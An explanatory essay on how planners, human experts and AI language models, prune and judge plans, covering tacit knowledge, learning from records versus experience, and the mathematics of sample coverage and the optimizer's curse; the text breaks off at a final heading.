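# Experience and tacit knowledge in judging plans: AI compared with human experts

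## Judging plans: the problem and its basic terms

A plan is a sequence of actions, or a proposed experiment or project, that a planner chooses for its expected results. Chess players plan moves, doctors plan treatments and scientists plan experiments. In each case, the planner can think of far more plans than it can examine closely, so it has to drop most of them early, often after only a glance. People with long experience do this well, but many of them cannot explain how. Computer programs now also draw up and rank plans, including research plans, and they learned to do so largely from records that people left behind. How well such a program can identify bad plans without an expert's experience, and how far its data limit its choices, are open questions.

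### Why a planner must discard most options

A task with six steps and 30 options at each step has 30⁶, or 729 million, possible sequences. In general, b options at each of d steps give bᵈ sequences, so every added step multiplies the total by b.

The figure of 30 comes from *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950), which estimated that a typical chess position has about 30 legal moves. Looking ahead three moves by each side gives about 30⁶ positions, which Shannon rounded up to a billion. A machine that scored one position every microsecond would need more than 16 minutes to choose a move. A whole game of 40 moves has about 10¹²⁰ variations, too many for any machine to search, however fast.

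In a laboratory, the tree may be only one step deep, but each branch takes a long time to explore. One researcher would need seven and a half years to run thirty candidate experiments of three months each.

A planner can make the search manageable by pruning, which means discarding an option without fully working out its consequences. If the planner keeps only the best 3 of the 30 options at each of the six steps, 3⁶ (729) sequences remain, a millionth of the original number. The planner still has to glance at 30 options from every point it reaches, about 11,000 glances in total, but each glance takes little effort.

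However, the right option may be among the 27 discarded. If it survives each cut with probability 0.95, the right sequence survives all six with probability 0.95⁶, or about 0.74, so the planner loses the best plan about one time in four. Over twenty steps, the probability of keeping it falls to 0.36. To limit the loss over six steps to 5%, each cut would have to be right more than 99% of the time. Still, judgement raises the chance of keeping the right sequence over six steps to 0.74, from about one in a million for a planner that keeps 3 of the 30 options at random.

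The calculation assumes a single right sequence, but losing the best plan matters less when dozens of others are nearly as good. It also assumes that 0.95 applies equally to every case. A planner might be almost always right about familiar options but always wrong about one unfamiliar kind, and then repeating the search would lose the same plan again. Shannon saw a similar danger in chess, where a quick screen tends to discard moves that look bad but are often very strong, such as leaving a piece where the opponent can take it.

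Alpha–beta pruning, a method for two-player games, carries no such risk because it picks the same move as the complete search. Once a program finds one reply that makes a move worse than another it has already examined, it can skip all the other replies to that move. At best, this cuts 729 million positions to roughly 27,000. But alpha–beta pruning needs known rules and a scoring method that the program can apply at will. Someone choosing between research projects has neither, so they have to prune on judgement.

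### Generator and judge

Planning involves two roles. The generator proposes options, and the judge estimates how good each one is. The roles may be filled by two programs, by two people, or by a single person or model. The split goes back at least to Newell and Simon's *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), which defined a problem as a generator of possible solutions together with a test for recognising a real one. In chess the exact test is checkmate, which comes too late to guide the early moves, so players and programs rely on approximate scores. Most planning also relies on estimates, so "judge" fits it better than "test".

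Either the judge or the generator can prune bad options. The judge can reject them after the generator produces them, or the generator can be selective enough never to produce them. Newell and Simon illustrated selective generation with school algebra. One could solve an equation by trying number after number, but a pupil who knows which rearrangements leave the solution unchanged, and which of those bring the equation closer to the form "X = something", solves it without a wrong turn. However, if a selective generator never proposes a good option, even a perfect judge cannot choose it.

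In a chapter of *Science and Method* that Bayesian Spectacles' *Henri Poincaré* reprints at length, the mathematician Henri Poincaré wondered which of the two arrangements describes the human mind. He thought inventing was mostly choosing, because anyone can combine known ideas and nearly all the combinations are worthless. Yet the worthless ones hardly ever came to mind. Perhaps the unconscious mind formed only promising combinations, or perhaps it formed great numbers of them blindly and a sense of mathematical beauty let only a few through. He leaned towards the second explanation but admitted that it was a guess. He also reported that the feeling of certainty that came with a new idea was sometimes wrong, so the idea still needed checking.

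A second distinction is between a prior and an estimate of value. A prior is what a planner expects before it examines the case, learned from earlier data or practice. A prior over options is an expectation about which options are likely to be worth considering. An estimate of value is an estimate of how well things would go if the planner took a given option. Shannon's design has a counterpart of each. One function determines whether a move is worth exploring before it is played out. Another scores the resulting position, counting a queen as 9, a rook as 5 and so on down to a pawn, with corrections for features such as weak pawns.

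An option's prior and its value often agree, so they are easy to confuse, but they differ when a common option is bad or a rare one is good. A chemist whose reaction has stalled will usually think of heating it, and in most cases should. But if the product breaks down in heat, heating has a high prior and a low value. A winning queen sacrifice in chess is the opposite case, with a low prior and a very high value.

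### Knowledge that experts cannot put into words

Poincaré thought the rules behind the choice were "felt rather than formulated", and asked how any mechanical sieve could apply rules that nobody could state. The philosopher Michael Polanyi later gave such knowledge its usual name, tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that a person uses reliably but cannot fully put into words. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) uses the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who knows how to stay upright may have no idea, or a wrong idea, of how it happens. Recognising things also takes tacit knowledge. A medical student can learn a list of symptoms from a textbook, but the list is of no use until the student has learned at the bedside what they look like in a patient. Much pruning depends on the same kind of recognition, as when someone sees that a position is lost or that an experiment will end in a muddle.

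One scientific example is the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it early in 1970, and other laboratories set out to build their own. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed the attempts in Britain and found nobody who had got one working from written sources alone. The builders who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or hired someone from one. Collins described one hidden difficulty in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The design had a large, heavy capacitor wired to the top electrode. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand the capacitor on the bench. That made the connecting lead too long, and its inductance (its opposition to a fast change in current) kept the laser from firing. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor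 up near the electrode, and built one too.

Not everything missing from those articles was tacit in the strict sense. Some of the physicists admitted to keeping details back. Nobody had noticed other details, because even the laboratories with working lasers did not fully understand them. One of these laboratories passed on equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, but an American laboratory successfully used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Some of the skill may be impossible to write down even in principle, as Collins holds is true of some knowledge in general.

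These differences matter for a machine that learns from text. Once somebody has written that the lead must be short, a program can use the fact as easily as a physicist can. But someone who reads a description of how to balance on a bicycle still has to learn by trying. One of the main points in dispute is how much of expert judgement could be written down but hasn't been, and how much can't be written down at all.

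### Three sources of judgement

Judgement about plans can come from a planner's own practice, from other people's records, or from reasoning from principles.

Planners learn from practice by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. This teaches them things that nobody has written down, and they learn faster when results arrive sooner. A programmer looking for a bug finds out within minutes whether a guess was right. A scientist may wait years to find out whether a research problem was a good choice, and so gets few such lessons in a career.

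Records are written accounts of other people's practice, such as articles, case notes and the scores of old games. Shannon proposed storing a few hundred standard chess openings in the machine, and remarked that this was hardly cheating, since masters also play the opening from memory. Records can hold far more cases than one person could live through, but they leave out whatever the writers did not notice or chose not to report, often including failed attempts.

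Someone reasoning from principles can judge a plan without any past cases. Newell and Simon used the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are cut off. The dominoes cannot, because the missing corners are the same colour and every domino covers one square of each colour. This short argument rules out every arrangement without trying any of them. Such arguments are rarely so complete outside mathematics, though a physicist will reject a perpetual-motion machine without examining its design.

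Most experts draw on all three together and could not say how much each contributes.

### How a language model gets its prior

Current AI systems learn from examples, by a method called deep learning, rather than from rules written out by their designers. The program makes a prediction, and an automatic procedure compares it with the right answer and slightly adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, known as weights, to reduce the error. Nobody has to state the resulting rule, and usually nobody can. Shannon believed that a computer would need an exact and complete description of every type of position it was to recognise, whereas a person could pick up the idea from one or two examples. If that were still true, machines would by definition be unable to acquire tacit knowledge. Learning from examples partly answers Poincaré's puzzle about the sieve, but it leaves open whether the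 examples contain what the expert knows.

A language model is a system of this kind that works mainly with text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers build one in stages. They first collect and clean the data. Training then starts with pre-training, in which the model works through billions or trillions of examples, largely by predicting the next word or part of a word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the company's account of a model it released in 2026, describes training data drawn from public information on the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic (computer-generated) data.

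Pre-training gives the model a prior. If a laboratory report reads "the cells died at 42 degrees, so we repeated the experiment at", a trained model will give high probability to somewhat lower temperatures and almost none to 90, because its training text contains many similar reports. This is a prior over what people write, and it serves as a prior over what is worth doing only as far as people did sensible things and wrote them down. This leaves two kinds of gap, which the theory treats separately. The data may not include the situations a plan would lead into (poor data coverage), and the trained model may give good answers very little probability (poor model coverage).

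Later training reshapes the prior. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples chosen for a particular kind of work. In reinforcement learning, they reward some of the model's own outputs and penalise others. If the reward depends on people's preferences, the model learns to produce what people like, which may not be what works. When an automatic check determines the reward, as with a mathematical answer or a piece of code, the model learns from its own successes and failures, which is practice in the ordinary sense. Such practice is possible only in fields where outputs can be checked quickly and easily. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, so one model can propose several options, compare them and drop some, acting as both generator and judge.

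A current language model has some experience. It has been trained on more records than any person could read and has had extensive practice at tasks with checkable answers. It can also reason from principles to some degree, but it lacks an expert's years of hands-on work in a laboratory or clinic.

### Who is judging whom

Whether a machine can judge plans well is a different question from whether human experts can judge plans that a machine has written. The two are easy to confuse because a common way to test a machine's plans is to show them to experts. In such a test, the experts are the judges and the machine only generates the plans. The experts' approval is good evidence about the plans only if they can tell which plans will succeed. They may reject a sound idea because it is unfamiliar, or overrate a weak one that reads well, since a clear and knowledgeable proposal from a human author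 has usually meant that the author knew the work.

Answering either question requires an agreed way to tell success from failure. This was simple for the TEA laser, because the beam of a working one could make the laboratory wall smoke. Collins also visited physicists who were building early detectors for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space predicted by Einstein's theory. He told Physics Today that it was impossible to say which detectors worked, because the physicists were still arguing over whether a working detector should detect anything. Success is similarly hard to judge for many research plans.

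Different kinds of evidence address different parts of the problem. Arguments can clarify what "experience" would have to mean for a machine to need it, and theory can predict how much a given gap in the data or the model will hurt performance, but neither measures how well any actual system judges plans. Studies of human experts show how people discard options and in which kinds of work their confidence is justified. Board games allow the cleanest comparison because a program can learn with or without human examples and the result of a game is clear, but the rules are fixed and it is easy to play more games. Programs that must plan from a fixed set of recorded data cannot run new trials, so they show what happens when a plan leads to situations the data does not cover.

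In a forecasting test, a model reads several proposed experiments and predicts which worked. These tests are cheap and have definite answers, but they measure prediction only if the model has not already read the results. Comparisons with expert opinion measure agreement with experts, who may be wrong. Research taste is the judgement of which problems and experiments are worth pursuing before their results are known. The most direct evidence of it comes from trials in which somebody carries out the chosen experiments. These trials are expensive, so they tend to be few and to favour experiments that finish quickly. Observing AI at work covers the long, untidy projects that such trials leave out, but people and AI share the decisions in those projects, so it can be hard to tell which of them ruled out the weaker ideas.

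## Arguments over whether a machine needs experience of its own

Philosophers and AI researchers have given four main answers to whether a machine can judge plans without an expert's years of practice. Some hold that nobody can put skilled judgement into writing, so a machine that learns from text will never have it. Others think a machine can learn this judgement from records of experts' choices, even when the experts cannot explain it. A third group wants machines to gather their own experience and rely much less on people's. The most optimistic answer is that enough reasoning can replace most experience. The answers overlap, since a machine could learn from records first and from practice later, but they differ on what the main obstacle is.

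### Judgement that nobody can write down

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Polanyi applied the idea of tacit knowledge to how scientists choose problems. His argument, which Rekveld reprints in *more Meno*, is based on a puzzle from Plato. Looking for the answer to a problem seems pointless, because someone who knows what they are looking for has no problem, and someone who doesn't know cannot expect to find it. Since scientists do find good problems and solve them, Polanyi concluded that they must sense something of the answer before they can state it. If people could state everything they knew, he argued, nobody could recognise a problem.

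Bradie (1974), in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, replied that the puzzle can be solved without tacit knowledge. Simon (1976), in *The Meno Paradox*, agreed, and described conditions under which the first half of the puzzle is false. People often know what they are looking for and still have a problem. Someone who wants two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 can check any pair in seconds, but still has to find 83 and 97. This answers Polanyi wherever a test for the solution exists. A scientist choosing a research topic has no such test and must rely on a fallible estimate of which topics will produce results. But the puzzle does not show that this estimate cannot be put into words.

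Polanyi made a stronger argument, that a rule is useless to someone without the skill to apply it. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) gives the example of staying upright on a bicycle. A rider who tips by an angle α at speed v should steer towards that side, along a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, but nobody learns to ride by studying this rule.

The brothers Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus, a mathematician and a philosopher at Berkeley, turned the same idea into an account of how people learn. In *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980) held that rules produce only the lowest level of skill and that higher levels come from concrete cases. *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus, 2004) illustrates the stages with driving. A novice changes to second gear when the speedometer reads 10.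 An advanced beginner also listens for a straining engine, a sound that has to be learned from examples because a list of features can't convey it. A competent driver notices too many such cues and has to choose a plan to decide which of them matter. With more practice, a proficient driver sees at once what matters, and an expert also sees what to do about it. On this account, experts are selective generators, in the sense used earlier, who seldom reject bad options because those options never come to mind.

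Dreyfus supported this with a test of Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. Kaplan played at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding numbers he heard at about one a second. He still more than held his own over a series of games. The result is good evidence that strong play needs little conscious calculation, though it comes from one player and one kind of chess. It does not show that the brain works without rules. In 1980 the brothers conceded that they had no argument in principle against stored rules and could say only that no experiment supported them. They also relied heavily on performers' own descriptions, which are weak evidence because, on this theory, performers cannot observe the processes involved.

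The weakest premise in the argument about machines is that a computer can only follow rules somebody has written for it. Dreyfus compared the novice to a computer running a program, which suited the software of 1980 but does not suit a network that learns from examples. A large store of cases, with a learned response to each type, is close to what the Dreyfus brothers meant by expertise. Dreyfus cited an estimate that an expert chess player can tell apart about 100,000 types of position. The brothers allowed that a player could build this store by studying positions as well as by playing.

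Dreyfus also argued that machines lack emotional involvement. He drew on Patricia Benner's study of nurses, in which trainees who did not feel joy at success and remorse over mistakes stopped improving. But training corrects a neural network after each error whether or not it feels anything. For Dreyfus's argument to hold, feelings would have to do something for a learner that this correction does not, and observations of nurses cannot establish that.

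The theory also applies to less of research than it seems to. *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (Rousse and Dreyfus, 2021) restates it and keeps an old qualification that experts do without problem-solving "when things are proceeding normally". Dreyfus accepted that experts do calculate in unfamiliar situations. New experiments are often unfamiliar on purpose, so intuition should help least with the plans that are hardest to judge.

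### Which kinds of tacit knowledge a machine could lack

Harry Collins, the sociologist who followed the attempts to build the TEA laser, later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. One is relational tacit knowledge, which people could state but don't, because they keep it secret, assume that everyone has it or have never noticed it. The need for a short lead on the laser was an example. A machine lacks this kind of knowledge only until somebody writes it down.

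Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, depends on the human body and brain. A rider cannot use Polanyi's bicycle rule, but a motorised bicycle could measure its own lean and calculate the steering many times a second. A machine that only judges plans needs facts about such skills rather than the skills themselves. Somebody can write down these facts, such as that few technicians can dissect a certain tissue without tearing it.

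Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and Collins holds that people acquire it only by taking part in that community's life. His example is cycling in traffic, which requires knowing how local drivers behave. Researchers similarly learn what counts as an adequate control, whose odd results deserve a second look, and which problems are no longer worth pursuing. Collins considers this the real barrier for machines, because they do not live in society. Language models weaken his argument, since they learn from an enormous volume of people's discussions and disputes and so take part indirectly. They would still miss what colleagues say only in person and anything that has changed since their training.

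### Inheriting experience from records

The case for learning from records starts with Polanyi's own argument that successfully teaching a skill doesn't prove the teacher can put it into words, because the pupil discovers from examples what the teacher could not say. In support, he cited an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, yet could not identify them when questioned. They had learned a distinction that no one had explained to them and that they could not explain themselves. The psychologist Eriksen disputed the result in 1956 but confirmed it in 1960.

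Training a model on expert decisions relies on the same process. The experts' choices serve as the right answers, and the experts don't have to explain them. Researchers have applied this to research taste by training models on publication decisions.

The weakest premise is that the record includes what the expert was responding to. The subjects in Lazarus and McCleary's experiment could learn because they saw the syllables as well as feeling the shocks. An archive of lung X-rays with diagnoses meets this condition because the images contain most of what the radiologist saw. A laboratory notebook entry that reads "abandoned, culture looked wrong" does not, because it gives the verdict without describing how the culture looked. Recording more, with cameras, instrument logs and interviews, should capture clues that a sensor can pick up, but it cannot recover options that the expert never thought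 of and so never wrote down.

A model that copies experts may also copy their mistakes, though it need not be worse than they are. Suppose three experts each pick the better of two plans 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote is then right 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784). A model that learns from many people's choices can improve on each of them in the same way, but pooling does not remove mistakes that the experts share. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, illustrate this with history. A machine that learned to reason from the experts of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one that learned from those of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People had to run experiments to expose the error, because more agreement among those experts would not have done so.

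### Gathering experience first-hand

Silver and Sutton have spent much of their careers on reinforcement learning, and they want machines to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They believe that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model, and that this data cannot contain new discoveries. They object mainly to what they call human prejudgement, as when an expert scores a proposed experiment before anyone has run it. A machine trained to earn such scores cannot find strategies that the expert undervalues, so its performance usually hits a ceiling. They would instead use grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. For instance, a person who eats a cake gives better feedback than an expert who only reads the recipe.

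Their best evidence is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a form a computer can check. It started from about 100,000 human proofs, generated 100 million more, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This shows that practice can take a machine well beyond the human examples it started with. But AlphaProof still started from human work, so programs that learned board games purely by playing against themselves are a cleaner test. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable field, because a computer can check a proof exactly, almost at once and for very little money.

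Outside such fields, the weak point is the claim that the world offers plenty of usable rewards. Silver and Sutton list dozens, including exam results, crop yields and energy consumption, and suggest that a machine working on global warming could learn from measurements of carbon dioxide levels. But those levels depend on the whole world economy, and one experiment would not visibly change them, so the measurements, though real, carry almost no information about whether that experiment was a good choice.

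Silver and Sutton concede part of this. They say that earlier systems of this kind never moved beyond simulators with one clear reward to open-ended problems, and that nobody can complete the trials of a new drug overnight. They propose that the machine build a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the results of an action, and use it to test plans in advance. That would reduce the number of real trials needed wherever the predictions were good, but the machine has to learn to predict from real results, so the simulator will be least reliable where those are scarce. Silver and Sutton would also let users' feedback determine which signals count as success, so human judgement would still set the goals.

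### Reasoning in place of experience

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, thinks that people greatly underestimate how much a sufficiently good reasoner could learn from very little. *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) tells a story in which the average IQ is 140 and the stars begin to flicker in code, one bit a second. After a month and a half, people have received about 4.2 million bits, which turn out to be a picture of another universe. They then have ten years to think before the next picture arrives. By the fifth, they can largely predict what they will see. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading one.

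The story rests on an argument about how much can be learned from evidence in principle. On average, one more bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Thirty ideal bits could therefore pick out one hypothesis from about a billion equally likely ones (2³⁰), and a single picture contains millions of bits. Yudkowsky accepts that repeated or irrelevant bits add nothing. He compares human scientists with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express, favours simple ones and reweighs them all as evidence arrives. No real computer could carry it out, but it shows that human scientists learn far less from evidence than is possible in principle.

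A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 that the apple video lacks the necessary evidence, however clever the viewer. Two apples side by side fall in parallel, not towards each other. To someone who has never heard of the Earth, that is evidence against the idea that masses attract. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart do attract each other, but with a force of only about two trillionths of a newton, and a light breeze pushes billions of times harder. To explain the fall by attraction, the viewer would have to assume an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. Simpler explanations would be that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship, or that the ground pulls on everything equally.

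Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed a 160 kg ball, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. According to titotal, scientists found the laws of physics by isolating one variable at a time in this way, and no amount of intelligence can isolate the variables in a video that somebody else chose to film. At the end of the post, titotal reveals that its pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

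Part of the dispute is about what Yudkowsky claimed. He said that the superintelligence would *consider* general relativity, and titotal argued mostly that it could not reasonably *believe* the theory. A planner has to generate hypotheses and also rank them, so that it can prune the unlikely ones. Yudkowsky makes a fair case that a powerful reasoner would be excellent at generating hypotheses, but titotal shows that a short video gives it little basis for ranking them.

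A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data* defended Yudkowsky by citing two early discovery programs, a machine at Cornell and a robot called Adam. The contributor argued that if narrow programs could already beat people by orders of magnitude on simple problems, a superintelligence was more likely to manage hard ones. But Adam ran its own laboratory experiments, so it is an odd example of a machine making discoveries without them.

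The apple is an extreme case, as titotal admits, because no real AI would have so little information. Language models are trained on text that includes the results of Cavendish's experiment and many others. In practice, an AI that used reasoning in place of experience would mostly be reasoning about other people's experience. This could still achieve a lot where the record contains the evidence needed for an answer but nobody has combined it.

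### Why research still needs experiments

Writing about AI and research in 2025, Oliver Sourbut defended the need for experiments by naming three factors that make research productive. Throughput is how many experiments researchers run and how quickly. Modelling efficiency is how much they learn from each result. Exploration quality is how well they choose what to try, which depends partly on research taste and partly on deliberate planning. A laboratory that doubles its throughput but picks experiments half as informative learns no more than before.

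Sourbut imagines the best reasoner in the world, very fast and with as much general knowledge as everyone else combined. It would choose its experiments better and need fewer of them, but it would still have to run them, because nobody yet has the facts it needs. The one exception would be if it could run them in a perfect simulation. He tentatively suspects that more thinking brings sharply diminishing gains until new results arrive.

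He also claims that taste is specific to a field. A few habits carry over, such as curiosity and planning for surprises, but an untrained person has no instinct for which test will reveal most about a new material. Researchers who change fields nearly always need some depth in the new one before they contribute. Taste also goes out of date, because each discovery moves current research further from the cases on which researchers formed their intuitions. In a fast-moving field like AI, this can happen quickly. A machine that learned from every textbook and expert interview would therefore gain a one-time benefit that would then fade.

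According to Sourbut, a machine could improve its taste by seeing far more experiments, learning more from each one, thinking for much longer, or absorbing researchers' logs and interviews. Copies of a model can share what they observe, so together they might see more experiments than any person does in a lifetime.

His account rests on general observation rather than measurements, and he leaves open how well taste transfers between fields and how quickly it becomes outdated. The evidence from people who change fields is ambiguous. They may need time in the new field because nobody can read everything, in which case a model that has read widely in all fields would have less catching up to do. His point about ageing is harder to answer, because a fixed set of training data has an end date, however broad it is.

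### What each position predicts

A high score on a test of judgement would by itself be only weak evidence for one of these views over the others, because current models learn from records, practise on checkable tasks and reason at length, and any of these could contribute to the score. Tests that vary one of them at a time are more informative.

If Polanyi and the Dreyfus brothers are right about what text leaves out, training models on more text should not close the gap between them and experienced people on plans that depend on handling materials or on unwritten local custom. The gap should be much smaller in mathematics, where most of the work is written down. If the inheritance view is right, a model trained only on experts' choices, without reasons or outcomes, should acquire most of their judgement and also repeat the mistakes they share.

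Silver and Sutton's argument implies that models that learn from results will come to favour some plans that experts reject but that work when tried. This should happen first where results can be checked quickly, and should rarely happen with models that learn only from expert ratings.

Yudkowsky's view implies that longer reasoning will keep improving a model's choices without new data, even in fields with few past cases. Sourbut and titotal would expect the gains to level off until someone runs an experiment. Sourbut's account also implies that a model's research judgement will get worse the further a question lies beyond the end of its training data, and that it will decline most quickly in fast-moving fields.

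## What theory says about priors, data coverage and choosing among plans

The four positions differ on where a machine's judgement could come from. Statistics and learning theory cannot settle this, but they can quantify how much worse a planner does when its prior gives good plans little probability, when its judge makes mistakes, or when its records leave out situations that a plan would lead to. Most of the formulas come from work on machines, but they also apply to human planners.

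### How many samples it takes to find a good plan

Suppose a model produces a good plan with probability p on each independent attempt. The probability that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the probability of getting at least one good plan is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each sampled plan has a probability p of being good and p is 0.01, 100 samples contain at least one good plan about 63% of the time. If p is one in a million, 100 samples contain one about 0.01% of the time. A 95% chance of finding a good plan takes roughly 3/p samples, which is 300 in the first case and three million in the second. A prior that makes good plans ten times as likely therefore saves as much time as a computer that generates plans ten times as fast.

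The simplest way to use such samples is best-of-N, in which a model draws N candidate answers and a judge keeps the one it scores highest. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, worked out what a trained model needs for best-of-N to succeed when the judge is exact. A single value of p is not enough to describe the model, because p varies from problem to problem. They use a coverage profile instead. Let g(y|x) be the probability that some source of good answers, such as a panel of experts, would give answer y to problem x, and let m(y|x) be the probability that the model would give it. The coverage profile at N is

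Cov(N) = Pr[ g(y|x) / m(y|x) ≥ N ],

where the problem x is random and the answer y comes from the good source. In words, it is the share of good answers that are at least N times rarer in the model's output than in the good source's. A low value is better.

In the simplest case, every problem has exactly one right answer. Then g is 1 for that answer, and Cov(N) is the share of problems on which the model gives the right answer a probability of 1/N or less. For example, if there are 1,000 problems, the model might give the right answer a probability of 0.1 on 600 of them, 0.01 on 300, and one in a million on the last 100. Only those last 100 have a probability of 1/1,000 or less, so Cov(1,000) is 10%. With 1,000 samples per problem and an exact judge, best-of-N solves practically all of the other 900 problems and almost none of these 100, so it also fails on about 10%.

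A low coverage profile is sufficient for best-of-N because a small multiple of N samples will usually include any answer whose probability is above 1/N. It is necessary because N samples nearly always miss an answer whose probability is far below 1/N. Chen and colleagues prove a general version, accurate up to constant factors, that also applies to problems with many acceptable answers.

### Why training loss can mislead

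Developers usually track a model's progress by its cross-entropy loss, which is the average of log(1/m) over the text it is learning to predict, where m is the probability the model gives that text. This average can improve while rare failures get worse. Suppose model A gives the right answer a probability of 0.05 on every problem, so its loss is ln 20, or about 3.0. Model B gives it a probability of 0.5 on 90% of problems and one in a million on the rest, for a loss of about 2.0. With one sample per problem, model B solves 45% of the problems and model A solves 5%. With 1,000 samples per problem, model A solves practically all of them, while model B fails on about 10%.

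Chen and colleagues saw something similar when they trained small models to find paths through networks of connected points. The models' average closeness to the training distribution improved throughout training, but their coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage better predicted whether best-of-N would find a correct path.

The loss can also be very high when coverage is good. If a biased coin lands heads once in 200 tosses on average, a learner that sees 100 tosses will probably see no heads and conclude that heads are impossible. The standard measure of its error, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is then infinite because heads can happen, even though the learner leaves only half a per cent of outcomes uncovered.

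The main theorem of *The Coverage Principle* shows that ordinary training to predict the next word tends to improve coverage, and does so faster than it improves the average loss. A model that makes a training example N times too unlikely incurs a penalty of log N, so a model that does this often cannot fit the data best. The resulting guarantee on coverage need not get worse as answers get longer, whereas the divergence can grow in proportion to their length. A cruder calculation based on the divergence alone would suggest that a model with a divergence of 3 needs about e³⁰, or ten trillion, samples to bring failures down to 10%.

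The theorem assumes that some setting of the model's weights can reproduce the training distribution, and that the problems in use resemble those in training. Chen and colleagues also assume that the training data contain good answers with reasonable frequency. If a tenth of the answers in the data are correct, a model that fails to cover 1% of the data could fail on 10% of the problems, since the missing 1% might consist entirely of correct answers. The theorem gives no guarantee for a kind of plan that nobody has written down.

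A model may still reach such a plan by reasoning, because many chains of reasoning can end in the same plan and their probabilities add up. The p in the formula is this total, so it can be much larger than the probability of any single chain. Longer reasoning helps find rare plans if it raises p, and the formula then applies with the higher value.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Once the samples include a good plan, the judge has to recognise it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, even when every estimate is right on average. This is because the highest estimate is more likely to be one that happens to be too high.

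Suppose three options are all worth zero, and the judge's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The option that looks best will appear to be worth 0.85 on average. This overestimate shrinks as the options' true values move apart, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the paper's figures, which had come from a faulty simulation. When the true values are one unit apart, the judge picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54 on average, not 0.22 as first published. When they are three units apart, the judge picks the best option 98% of the time and the average overestimate falls to 0.07.

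More options make the effect larger. Suppose a judge scores 100 plans, and the plans' true values and the judge's errors are independent and both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is the sum of a true value and an error, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking plan scores about 3.5. True values and errors contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of any high score is error, and the chosen plan's true value is only about 1.8.

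The general rule is

expected true value = score × (variance of true values) / (variance of true values + variance of errors),

for scores measured from the average plan. The judge in this example is still very useful. A random choice would be worth 0 on average and a perfect judge would get 2.5, so a judge whose errors are as large as the real differences between plans captures about 70% of what is available. If the errors had a standard deviation of 3, the chosen plan would be worth only about 0.8. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it would be worth about 2.2. If experience makes a judge more accurate, this is one way to express what it is worth.

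So far every plan has been equally hard to judge. Suppose five of the 100 are replaced with unfamiliar plans that are just as good on average, but that the judge scores with an error of standard deviation 4. Their scores spread about three times as widely as the others, so the highest of the five beats the highest of the 95 about two times in three. When an unfamiliar plan is chosen, it scores around 6 but is worth only about 0.4, because just one seventeenth of its score reflects real value. The average value of the chosen plan falls from 1.8 to about 0.9.

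Drawing more plans makes this worse. With 1,000 plans in the same proportions, the chosen plan is almost always an unfamiliar one, and the average value drops to about 0.5. If all 1,000 had been familiar, the average would have risen to 2.3.

### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior about how good such options usually are, which pulls extreme scores back towards the average. In the example, the planner would divide a familiar plan's score by 2 and an unfamiliar plan's score by 17. This brings the average value of the plan it chooses back to about 1.8. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested a method of this kind at Meta. It reduced the bias more than existing methods did, even when the data departed substantially from its assumptions.

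However, the correction improves the choice only if the planner knows which scores are unreliable. A planner that believed all its errors had a standard deviation of 1 would halve every score. That would leave the ranking unchanged, so it would keep choosing unfamiliar plans. With the right correction, an unfamiliar plan would need a score of about 30 to match a familiar one that scored 3.5. Scores that high almost never occur, so the planner in effect stops choosing unfamiliar plans, even though one of the five is the best of all 100 in 5% of cases. To find it, the planner would need a more accurate judge or a trial.

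### When more samples make the choice worse

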